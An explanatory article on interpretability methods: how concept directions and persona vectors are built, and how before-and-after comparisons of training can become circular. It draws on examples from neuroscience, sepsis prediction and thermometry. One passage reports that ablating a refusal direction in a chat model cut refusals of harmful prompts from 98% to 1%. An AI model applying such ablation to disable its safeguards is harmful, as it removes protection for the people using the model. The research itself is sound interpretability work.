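# How the choice of probe shapes explanations of what training does to a model

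## Concept directions and how they are used to explain training

A concept direction is a vector inside a neural network that researchers take to stand for something people already have a word for, such as truthfulness, refusal, toxicity or "evil". Researchers can use such a vector to detect the concept in a running language model, make the model express more or less of it, and explain what a training method did to the model. This practice is part of interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. Early work of this kind, popular in the second half of the 2010s, dealt mostly with grammar. Researchers tested whether they could recover a sentence's length or a word's syntactic category from a network's internal numbers. Newer work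 applies the same approach to character traits and dispositions, often both before and after training.

### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) lists 26, 42 and 46 layers for the three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, usually a few thousand of them, called the activation. Each layer adds its output to the list it received, and interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. Most of the measurements below come from the residual stream.

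An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The working assumption behind concept directions is that some concepts correspond to straight lines in this space, and that the more of a concept is present, the further along its line the activation lies.

One way to find such a line is to train a probe. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a concept probe as a classifier that predicts a concept from another model's hidden activations. It needs a labelling function, a rule that assigns each input a value for the concept, and the researcher has to supply that rule. The usual linear version is logistic regression:

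p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w · h is their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The function σ converts w · h plus an offset b into a probability p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is near 1 on examples with the label and near 0 on examples without it. The weights w then serve as the concept direction. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses a probe with no offset and scales the final weights to length 1 before using them as a direction.

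The other common method needs no training. Collect a contrast set, meaning examples with the concept and examples without it, average the activations on each half, and subtract:

v = (mean of h with the concept) − (mean of h without it)

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, obtained a "truthfulness direction" in this way from simple statements that are plainly true or false, such as claims about which country a city is in. They then used the difference in means as a probe by putting it in place of w in the logistic formula, so the two methods overlap. They can still produce different vectors from the same data, because the difference in means depends only on the average of each group, while logistic regression fits whatever separates the groups.

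The standard operations on a concept direction are simple arithmetic. Suppose a toy model's activations each consist of two numbers, and average (4, 1) on examples with the concept and (1, −3) on examples without it. The difference in means is v = (3, 4). Its length, written ‖v‖, is 5, so the unit vector, v̂, is (0.6, 0.8). The table applies the standard operations to a new activation, h = (2, 1).

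| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | h · v̂ | 2.0 |
| Cosine similarity | h · v / (‖h‖ ‖v‖) | 0.89 |
| Steering, with strength c = 1 | h + c v̂ | (2.6, 1.8), whose projection is 3.0 |
| Removal | h − (h · v̂) v̂ | (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0 |

Projection measures how far the activation extends along the direction, and it grows when the whole activation gets longer. Cosine similarity ignores length and runs from −1 to 1. It can also compare two directions, such as the "truthfulness" vectors of two models. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions have a cosine close to zero, so a value of 0.7 is far from chance, but the two directions are still about 45 degrees apart.

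Steering and removal change the model while it runs. The strength of steering needs a scale, since the typical length of an activation can change a great deal over the course of training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, therefore set the strength as a fraction of the average activation length at the layer they steer. The effects can be drastic. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. The model normally refused 98% of harmful test prompts, and after they removed the direction it refused 1%. When they added the direction on harmless prompts, refusals went from none to all of them. (They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't".)

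Results like these are why researchers use interventions as well as probes. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. An intervention shows that something downstream responds to the direction, but Barez and colleagues say that the claim that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than the claim that one has identified the mechanism behind it.

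### Fine-tuning

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token on an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on smaller, more selective data. The whole series of fine-tuning stages that turns a base model into an assistant is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are example responses. The model assigns a probability to each token of an example, a number called the loss measures how poor those predictions were, and the training algorithm shifts every trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Other stages use pairs of preferred and rejected responses (direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the best-known method) or rewards for answers that a program can check.

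In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training a small set of added weights for three passes over the data. In one training example, the user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the response recommends gaslighting and isolation. The loss depends only on how well the model predicts the tokens of such examples, and it has no term for "evil". Training changes the weights, and through them the activations that the model computes for any given text. Saying that the model became more evil therefore requires a separate measure of evil.

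### How to build a persona vector

A persona vector is a difference-in-means direction for a character trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents an automated procedure for extracting these vectors from only a trait's name and a plain-language description. The main traits in the paper are evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts).

*Neural Transparency* (2025), a study of tools for people who design their own chatbots, applies the recipe to a small Llama model and describes each stage. For empathy, a separate language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote five pairs of contrasting instructions. In one pair, the first instruction tells the chatbot to respond with deep understanding and genuine care, and the second tells it to be detached and treat the person's emotional state as irrelevant. Haiku also wrote 40 situations likely to bring out the trait, such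 as a close friend unexpectedly losing a job. The Llama model responded to every situation under each of the ten instructions, producing 400 responses.

Models do not always follow these instructions, so the next step is to filter their responses. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed the trait. Responses to the trait-eliciting instructions were kept if they scored above 50, and responses to the opposite instructions if they scored below 50. Without this filter, the "evil" half of a contrast set could contain many polite refusals, and the subtraction would then measure something other than the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who extracted persona vectors from models at many points during pretraining, also discarded incoherent text. They found the filter crucial at the early points, when the model has barely learned the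 language.

For each response that passed, the researchers averaged the activations over all its tokens. They then averaged over the responses in each half and subtracted the second half's average from the first half's. This produces one vector per layer, so researchers also have to choose a layer. *Neural Transparency* used the layer where projections best matched the intended strength of the trait in a separate batch of test prompts. Grant and colleagues used layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

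The details vary between studies. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five phrasings of each instruction. Because base models do not follow instructions reliably, they replaced the instruction with a description of a third person: "Alex operates with intent to cause harm". They acknowledge that nobody has precisely defined "persona" for language models. In practice, a persona in their work is a written description and a rubric for scoring responses. An "evil" vector is therefore the average difference between responses to one set of instructions that a judge scored as evil and responses to the opposite instructions that it did not. A team using another description or a stricter judge would get a somewhat different vector and could reasonably give it the same name. Experiments are needed to show how much of the ordinary meaning of "evil" such a vector captures, and the usual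 first check is to steer the model with it, as Anthropic did.

### Four steps from a direction to an explanation

Explanations of training that rest on a concept direction mostly take the same form:

1. Choose a direction.
2. Name it after a concept.
3. Measure the model along it before and after training.
4. State a conclusion about the concept.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) uses concept directions to explain how post-training changed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed components prominent in emotionally neutral text. They named each resulting vector after the emotion word in the story prompt. They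 then gave the same emotionally charged and neutral prompts to the base and post-trained models, and measured the cosine similarity between each emotion vector and the activation just before the Assistant's response. After post-training, the similarity was higher for vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lower for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". The researchers concluded that post-training moved the Assistant toward less pleasant and less excited emotional states.

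Sofroniew and colleagues used the same vectors to measure the model before and after post-training. They state that this assumes the vectors keep their meaning across post-training, but they did not measure whether the directions had moved. The assumption has some support, because the shifts were consistent across neutral and charged prompts, and the sample responses they print became blunter and more sombre, which readers can see without the vectors.

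The alternative is to re-estimate the direction on each version of the model, so that the third step becomes a comparison between directions. Du and colleagues found that the truthfulness directions of a base model and its post-trained descendants were very similar, and that a probe built on the base model classified the chat model's activations about as well as the chat model's own probe (81% against 82% on a set of general facts, 96% against 95% on cities). They concluded that post-training generally preserves the internal representation of truthfulness. They reached the opposite conclusion for refusal. The base model's refusal direction had a low cosine similarity with the chat model's, and after they removed it from the chat model, the model still refused 95% of harmful prompts, against 98% before. The contrast is informative because the same method gave different answers for different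 concepts. However, the conclusion about truthfulness rests on what separates true from false in short factual statements, which is narrower than the word "truthfulness" suggests.

Fixed and re-estimated directions can also measure different things, even when the results are described in the same terms. Hollowell repeated the emotion-vector procedure on the three sizes of Gemma 2, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and extracted new vectors from every model. At the layer chosen for the analysis, none of the preregistered measures of how the emotions are arranged changed by more than the threshold set in advance. This is consistent with the finding about Claude, because the emotion vectors can keep their arrangement while the model's activations shift from one of them toward another.

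Even when the measurements are agreed on, they can be explained in more than one way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on a probe for whether a model represents that it is being tested, trained at several stages of the Olmo models. The probe directions were nearly identical across the post-trained stages, with cosines of at least 0.998. Between the base model and the later stages, the cosine was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. The paper concludes that post-training stabilizes a direction already present in the base model. Yet a cosine of 0.72 is an angle of about 44 degrees, and the same passage also calls the base direction distinct. One could equally conclude that post-training rotated the direction considerably and then kept it nearly fixed.

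The name given to a direction deserves as much scrutiny as the choice of direction. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers use even the words "concept" and "feature" inconsistently, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined well enough to label. The measurement in the third step does not depend on the name. If Sofroniew and colleagues had called their "gloomy" vector "direction 87", every cosine would have been the same, and anyone with the model, the prompts and the vector could check it. But the conclusion would no longer have been about gloominess, because that label came from the second step, not from the measurement. When a study concludes that training made a model gloomier, or left its representation of truth intact, it remains an open question which part of that conclusion is a fact about the model and which part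 follows from the choice of direction and its name.

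## Four ways an explanation can become circular

An explanation of training is circular to the extent that the researchers' choices guarantee its conclusion. Complete circularity is probably rare. More often, the conclusion depends on both the model and the choices, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In studies of concept directions, the choices can influence the conclusion through the definition of the concept, the parts of the model chosen for study, the training itself, or labels that several steps share.

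### The projection is the concept

Suppose researchers choose a vector v, name it "evil", and argue as follows:

1. A model's evil is its average projection on v.
2. Fine-tuning lowered the average projection from 3 to 1.
3. Therefore, fine-tuning made the model less evil.

Given line 1, line 3 only restates line 2 with the word "evil" added. Line 2 is a real finding, since fine-tuning could have left the projection unchanged or raised it. But line 3 will lead a reader who takes "evil" in its ordinary sense to believe something that nobody has shown.

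Defining a trait by its probe can make a circular claim look like a causal explanation. If "evil" means the projection on the evil vector, then "The model became less evil because training lowered its projection on the evil vector" means only that the projection fell because the projection fell. The explanation gains content once researchers measure evil in some other way, such as by asking people to judge the model's responses. They can then test whether lowering the projection improved the responses, and they may find that it did not.

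To reach a conclusion about evil in the ordinary sense, the argument needs the further premise that projection on v rises and falls with evil, both before and after training. Adding this premise removes the circularity, but the premise needs its own evidence.

### Selecting parts of a model with the direction that scores them

Some explanations go further and name the parts of the network responsible. Because the residual stream is a running total, researchers can split it into the contributions of individual neurons (the small units that make up part of each layer) and project each contribution on v. The argument might then run:

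1. Of the model's 10,000 neurons, pick the 100 that contribute most along v.
2. These 100 contribute far more along v than neurons in general.
3. After training, they contribute less.
4. Therefore, these are the model's evil neurons, and training suppressed them.

Line 2 is true by selection, and chance alone can produce line 3. If no neuron contributes anything along v, and the measurements on a small batch of prompts are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the top 100 of 10,000 neurons will still average about 2.7. The average for those same neurons will drop to about 0 on fresh prompts, even with no training in between.

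Neuroscientists call this mistake "double dipping", which means using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, demonstrated it with brain scans of people judging whether pictured objects were animate or, in another task, whether they were pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to select voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) that responded differently in any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on one half of the data and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the type of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, but the same procedure did about as well on random numbers.

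When the researchers selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, so double dipping had exaggerated a real effect. Accuracy for the task fell to chance, so that apparent effect had come entirely from double dipping.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues found this mistake at least once in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, although they did not think that all 57 were wrong in their main claims. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimated that a related problem, circular reasoning that presents existing knowledge as new discovery, had affected more than three thousand studies in a decade. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example closer to before-and-after studies of training.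 Researchers see no overall change in a group of neurons, split the group by baseline activity, and then find that activity increased in the neurons that started low. Noise in the baseline alone can produce that pattern.

Concept directions are open to the same error even when nobody selects any neurons. A concept direction is a list of weights, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat selection as a special case of weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1. They point out that a linear classifier can always perfectly separate 100 points in 100 dimensions, even if both groups come from the same distribution. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a contrast set may have only a few hundred examples.

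A difference in means has this weakness too. Take 400 activations of 4,000 numbers each, all of them independent noise, and split them at random into two halves. Along their own difference in means, the two halves will lie about 6.3 standard deviations apart. New examples will show no separation at all. (The numbers in a real activation are correlated, so the effect there is smaller.)

Researchers test probes on held-out examples, which solves this part of the problem. But even with perfect measurements, neurons chosen for their contribution along v will score highly along v, and a different vector would have selected different neurons. A test on fresh prompts can therefore confirm that the 100 neurons contribute along v without confirming that v represents what it is named after.

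### Training along the direction that is measured

Researchers can also build the direction into the training:

1. During training, push the model's activations away from v.
2. Afterwards, the average projection on v is lower.
3. Therefore, the training removed the model's evil.

One way to lower the projection on v is to add to the loss a penalty that grows with the projection. Training then lowers the projection for the same reason it lowers prediction errors, which is that doing so reduces the loss. Line 2 shows whether the optimization worked, but it is weak evidence about how evil the model is, because training can reduce the penalty in more than one way.

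Suppose that in a toy model with two-number activations, the ordinary concept corresponds to the direction (0.6, 0.8), but the researchers penalize the direction (1, 0). The average activation is (3, 1) before training and (0, 3.25) afterwards. The projection on the penalized direction drops from 3 to 0, so anyone who measured only that projection would report complete success. But the projection on (0.6, 0.8) is 2.6 both before and after training.

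Preventative steering can create the same circularity, because it adds a persona vector during fine-tuning and researchers can later measure the model along that vector. In all these cases, the model's behaviour is a better test than the projection, as long as the behaviour score does not itself depend on v.

### Shared labels and judges

That proviso can fail even if no one uses v to score behaviour:

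1. A judge model scores responses for evil, and its scores determine the contrast set from which v is computed.
2. The same judge selects the training data and scores the model's responses after training.
3. After training, the projection on v and the judge's scores have both fallen.
4. Therefore, a change in the model's internal evil explains the change in its behaviour.

The two measurements in line 3 can agree because they share the judge's errors. If the judge mistakes bluntness for evil, v will partly capture bluntness, training on the selected data will make the model less blunt, and the judge will give it a lower score for evil. Both numbers will fall as the explanation predicts, even if the model is as malicious as before. Human labels can have the same effect, for example if researchers train a toxicity probe and a toxicity classifier on the same labelled comments.

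Research on predicting sepsis offers a plain case of shared labels. Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of organs caused by the body's response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hospital databases contain huge numbers of measurements from intensive care, but they usually do not record exactly when a patient developed sepsis. Researchers therefore compute the label from the measurements by applying clinical guidelines. Two prediction studies, for instance, labelled a patient as having an inflammatory syndrome (SIRS, which the older guidelines treat as a step towards sepsis) if at least two of these criteria were met:

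- a heart rate above 90 beats per minute
- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- a respiratory rate above 20 breaths per minute
- a white blood cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per microlitre

The studies then gave the same measurements to the prediction model as inputs. In *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019) object that a learning algorithm will naturally put large weights on whatever went into the label. High accuracy then confirms that the algorithm has recovered the guideline, but doesn't test whether the guideline identifies the right patients.

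Their alternative was to have senior intensive-care doctors record every day, for about a year, whether each patient had sepsis. The doctors were told to use their own judgement rather than apply the guidelines strictly. Pairs of doctors agreed almost perfectly (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but agreement between the doctors' labels and labels computed from the newest guideline was only 0.34 on a similar scale. A model trained on the doctors' labels for 620 patients scored 81.7 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect) when predicting sepsis 8 to 12 hours ahead. Earlier models trained on computed labels had scored about 83, although the tasks were not directly comparable.

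With independent labels, the results could also contradict the guideline. Under the guideline, a high level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys filter out, counts as a sign of organ failure. But in the linear model trained on the doctors' labels, higher creatinine lowered the predicted risk. Schamoni and colleagues suggest a possible biological reason, but warn that correlated inputs make individual weights hard to interpret. Even if this finding is wrong, an algorithm that learns to reproduce the guideline is unlikely to produce one like it.

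The earlier models did learn something about how patients deteriorate, because they predicted a label some hours ahead and a patient's present measurements do not fix the future ones. The doctors were not fully independent, since they saw many of the same measurements. The low agreement of 0.34 does not show which set of labels is better, but it does show that replacing one reasonable definition of sepsis with another changes the answer for many patients. Nobody could have learned this from the computed labels alone.

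### One shift, three conclusions

To see how much the choice of direction can matter, suppose training shifts the toy model's average activation by (−2, +1). Three teams measure this shift, each with its own unit vector for "evil".

| Direction | Projection of the shift | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −2 | Training greatly reduced evil |
| (0.6, 0.8) | −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4 | Training slightly reduced evil |
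| (0, 1) | +1 | Training increased evil |

None of the teams made an arithmetic error, and they all agree on how the activations changed. A team that used (0.45, 0.89) would report almost no change.

Whether two directions give the same sign depends on where the shift lies relative to both, so their similarity alone is not enough to predict it. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0.8 but give opposite signs, while (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of only 0.6 and give the same sign.

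This can be made exact. Let a and b be the unit vectors of two concept directions, with an angle p between them. Let s be the shift divided by its length, and let t be the angle between s and a. If the shift has a negative projection on a, reverse it before measuring t. That flips the sign of both projections, so it makes no difference to whether they agree. Now split s and b into a part along a and a part at right angles to a:

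s = cos t · a + sin t · u

b = cos p · a + sin p · w

Here u and w are unit vectors perpendicular to a. The projection of s on b is then

s · b = cos t cos p + sin t sin p (u · w)

The term u · w lies between −1 and 1. In the worst case it is −1, and the right-hand side becomes cos(t + p), which is positive only if t + p is below 90 degrees. In that case, the two directions must agree on whether the concept increased or decreased. If t + p is above 90 degrees, some directions at angle p from a will give the opposite sign.

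In the example, the reversed shift lies 26.6 degrees from (1, 0), and the direction (0.6, 0.8) lies 53.1 degrees from (1, 0). The reversed shift and (0.6, 0.8) are therefore at most 79.7 degrees apart. This is less than 90 degrees, so (0.6, 0.8) had to agree. For (0, 1) the limit is 116.6 degrees, so agreement was not guaranteed.

The condition becomes demanding when the shift is mostly unrelated to the chosen direction:

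| Cosine between the shift and the first direction | Angle t | The second direction must lie within | Cosine between the directions must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 64° | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 44° | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 30° | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 17° | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 6° | 0.995 |

Fine-tuning usually changes many things at once, so a cosine of 0.3 or less between a shift and any one concept direction would be unsurprising. The two evaluation-awareness directions in the smaller Olmo model are 44 degrees apart, so a shift would have to lie within 46 degrees of one to guarantee that its projections onto both have the same sign.

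This is the worst case. If the parts of s and b that lie off the first direction are unrelated to each other, u · w will be close to zero in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the signs will usually agree even when t + p is well above 90 degrees. But two directions for the same concept probably do not differ at random. One might include some bluntness and the other some formality, and training might change exactly those. Computing the second projection is safer than relying on the angle and takes only one more dot product. Even when the signs agree, the sizes may differ, as with −2 and −0.4, which differ by a factor of five.

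### Defining a concept by its measurement

One could reply that the three teams do not disagree, because each has defined "evil" differently. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the classic statement of this view in 1927, when he wrote that by any concept we mean "nothing more than a set of operations". He worked with pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to invent new ways to measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces how others turned his remark into a general doctrine, operationalism, which was especially influential in psychology.

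An operationalist can define a model's evil as its projection on v, but each direction then defines a separate concept that strictly needs its own name, which few researchers would accept. Bridgman drew the same conclusion about length, which people measure with rulers over short distances and with light over astronomical ones. He allowed the two procedures to share a name for practical purposes, as long as they gave the same results wherever both could be used. The three directions in the example would not meet that condition, so they could not share the name "evil".

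The definition also guarantees that the measurement is valid. As the philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out, if a concept means nothing beyond the way it is measured, it is pointless to ask whether the measurement is good. No result could show that v was a poor measure of evil. Yet researchers filter their contrast sets and test their vectors by steering, which would be pointless if v were a good measure by definition. They evidently mean more by "evil" than the projection, so they need evidence that the projection measures it.

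Bridgman himself described a "vicious circle" of this kind. Physicists had calculated the diameter of an electron from the equations of electrodynamics, and he noted that nobody could then use that diameter to check whether the equations hold at such a small scale. He also distinguished theoretical constructs that we can reach only through the operations that define them from those that we can also reach in other ways. He considered stress inside a solid body real because it was of the second kind. By this standard, we at first know a new concept direction only through the operation that defines it. We have more reason to consider it real if other operations, such as steering, give the results we would expect if its name were right.

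### How thermometers improved without a standard to check them against

Independent checks are not always available at the start. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this "the problem of nomic measurement" in his history of thermometers. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, breaks it into four steps:

1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We cannot observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the length of a column of mercury.
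3. The inference requires a law that gives X as a function of Y.
4. We cannot test that law, because to do so we would already need to know X.

The same difficulty arises with a concept direction. Here X is how strongly the model represents a concept, Y is the projection onto that direction, and the assumed law is that X increases steadily with Y.

This was a practical problem for early thermometers. Even if makers mark the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100 on every thermometer and divide the distance between them evenly, their readings differ in the middle. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26.

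In the 18th century, Jean-André De Luc looked for an independent way to check thermometers. He mixed known amounts of hot and cold water and calculated what the temperature of the mixture should be. When the calculation gave 40, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so De Luc concluded that mercury was the most accurate. But his check was valid only if it always takes the same amount of heat to warm water by one degree. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and therefore the test.

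In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, reasoning that they should if the type was accurate. Mercury thermometers disagreed at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 and one made of crystal read 360.5. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other over the range he tested. These results showed, without assuming any theory of heat, that mercury thermometers were unreliable at high temperatures. They could not prove that air thermometers were accurate, because instruments that agree can share an error.

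Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers, to correct for the air in some thin connecting tubes, where the amounts of air were small enough that he could tolerate the mercury thermometers' errors. Chang sees this as typical of how measurement improves. He calls the process "epistemic iteration", in which scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. For example, people first judged hot and cold by sensation, then built instruments to match those sensations, and later used the instruments to correct them. Chang's comparison, reported in the NYU notes, is to scratched glasses that still let the wearer see the scratches.

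Scientists could improve thermometers because they could check the readings against each other and against what happened when they mixed hot and cold water. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, says circularity can be a threat when there is no such independent way to assess whether a procedure measures its target. He adds that the problem is harder in psychology than in physics, because traits such as intelligence have many dimensions and psychologists have few established laws that connect them to anything observable. Language models are easier to study in one respect, since researchers can record every activation and repeat an experiment exactly. But even with this access, "evil" is at least as hard to pin down as intelligence.

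### Construct validity and the need for a starting point

Psychologists developed a way to work under these conditions. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) distinguish four kinds of validity. Two of them involve comparing a test with an outcome it is supposed to predict, such as success in a job. Even in this simple case, they write, the investigator correlates the test with an independent measure of the outcome, which the computed sepsis labels do not provide.

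Researchers use construct validity when no single outcome can settle whether a test measures a trait. They state what else should be true if it does, then check as many of those predictions as they can. Success with very different kinds of evidence counts for more than repeated success with similar kinds. Ten benchmarks scored by the same judge therefore add less support for an "evil" vector than one benchmark and one experiment that doesn't use that judge.

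*Case Study*, an online assessment of probing classifiers, applies this approach to the claim that a model represents a concept. It lists seven things that should hold if the claim is true. A successful probe confirms one of them by construction: a classifier can read the concept from the activations. The others include that the probe does better than one trained on random labels, that it works on new kinds of text, and that the model uses the information. According to the assessment, most studies test few of these. That judgment covers only probes, and work on persona vectors usually tests more of them because it includes steering.

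Some philosophers require more than successful predictions. By Denny Borsboom's definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, a test is valid only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. This is why training along v is so damaging to later measurements along v. Even if the projection used to vary because the model's disposition varied, training has now added another cause of variation, much as a hand on a thermometer's bulb raises the reading without warming the room.

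The best defence of concept directions is that every measurement starts from a stipulation. Someone had to declare that water freezes at 0 degrees and boils at 100, and nobody could have justified the even spacing between them before thermometers existed. A vector computed from contrasting descriptions of evil is no more arbitrary than the first thermometers were. Researchers could never start using a direction if they first had to prove that it captured the concept.

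This defence excuses a lot. Researchers may provisionally name a vector "evil" and report how training changes the projection on it, as long as they state that definition with their conclusion. They may use one imperfect probe to help build a better one. Disagreement between two directions for the same concept is acceptable at an early stage, and may be the most useful thing they find.

Researchers can stipulate a definition, but that only fixes what a word means within their study. Voxels they selected from random numbers still carry no information, and two scores from one judge are still not independent evidence. Stipulating a definition also doesn't justify keeping it when other evidence counts against it. For example, even spacing on a water thermometer was as legitimate a starting point as even spacing on a mercury one, but people stopped relying on the water thermometer's spacing once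 they compared the two.

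## Choosing a direction and finding out what it captures

To get from a word like "refusal" to a vector of several thousand numbers, researchers make at least six decisions, each of which has several defensible answers.

| Decision | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Contrast set | Harmful against harmless requests, or refused against answered ones |
| Token position | The last token of the prompt, or an average over the whole response |
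| Layer | Any of several dozen |
| Estimator | Difference in means, logistic regression, or something in between |
| Removal of unwanted components | None, or subtracting a direction for topic, tone or gender |
| Rule for picking the best candidate | Highest accuracy, strongest steering, or least response to something irrelevant |

Some of these decisions matter little in some settings. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of steering a model's personality, varied the language model that wrote the contrasting instructions. The resulting vectors steered Llama 3 8B well even when a small open model had written the instructions. This result doesn't show what would happen if the content of the instructions changed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues leave to future work how much their persona vectors would change with a broader set of prompts.

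The choice of layer and token position can depend on what the direction is used for. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3 8B at layer 16, using the second-to-last token of the prompt. To remove refusal from the same model, they used layer 12, which they chose by searching over layers, and the marker that ends the user's turn.

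The estimator can change what a direction responds to. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) studied ResNet50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A logistic-regression probe for "car" responded most to whole scenes with cars, roads and buildings, while a probe trained to match the car's outline in each picture responded to shiny metal parts. But replacing logistic regression with a difference in means had almost no visible effect.

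They also calculated whether a small step along the "dog" direction would raise the network's predictions for dog breeds. It did about 70% of the time, while an irrelevant direction should do so about 50% of the time. Several late layers did not show this effect, even though concepts are usually easier to read from later layers. Choosing the layer with the most accurate probe could therefore mean choosing one where the "dog" direction lacks this effect on predictions.

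### Control tasks

Accuracy is nevertheless the usual criterion. The best-known criticism of it comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. The probe had to give each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. A high score could mean that ELMo's activations encode grammar, or that the probe had learned which words usually get which tags.

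To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
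|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

On layer 1 the two probes are equally accurate, but the neural network probe can memorize almost any assignment of tags, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Which layer looks better also depends on the measure, since layer 1 is 0.6 points ahead of layer 2 on accuracy but 5.4 points behind on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may simply give probes easier access to each word's identity.

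One weakness of control tasks is that a high score may reflect the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that obtains labels by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. That assumption fails because each random label depends only on which word it is assigned to, and activations do contain information about the word.

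Researchers still use the method, with controls designed for the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers insert it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the success labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and success but removes any other relationship between the activations and success. All 50 main probes beat this control. The average difference was 0.263 in the Qwen model and slightly larger, 0.284, in the Llama one.

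Those differences are in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the label scores higher than one without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The result rules out position as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out other attributes that accompany success at a given position.

### Probes that never saw the concept

A probe that avoids memorizing can still learn the wrong thing if something else in the data correlates with the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from such correlations. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then ran the probe on more pictures without the object and collected the false alarms, such as pictures without a horse that the "horse" probe classified as containing one.

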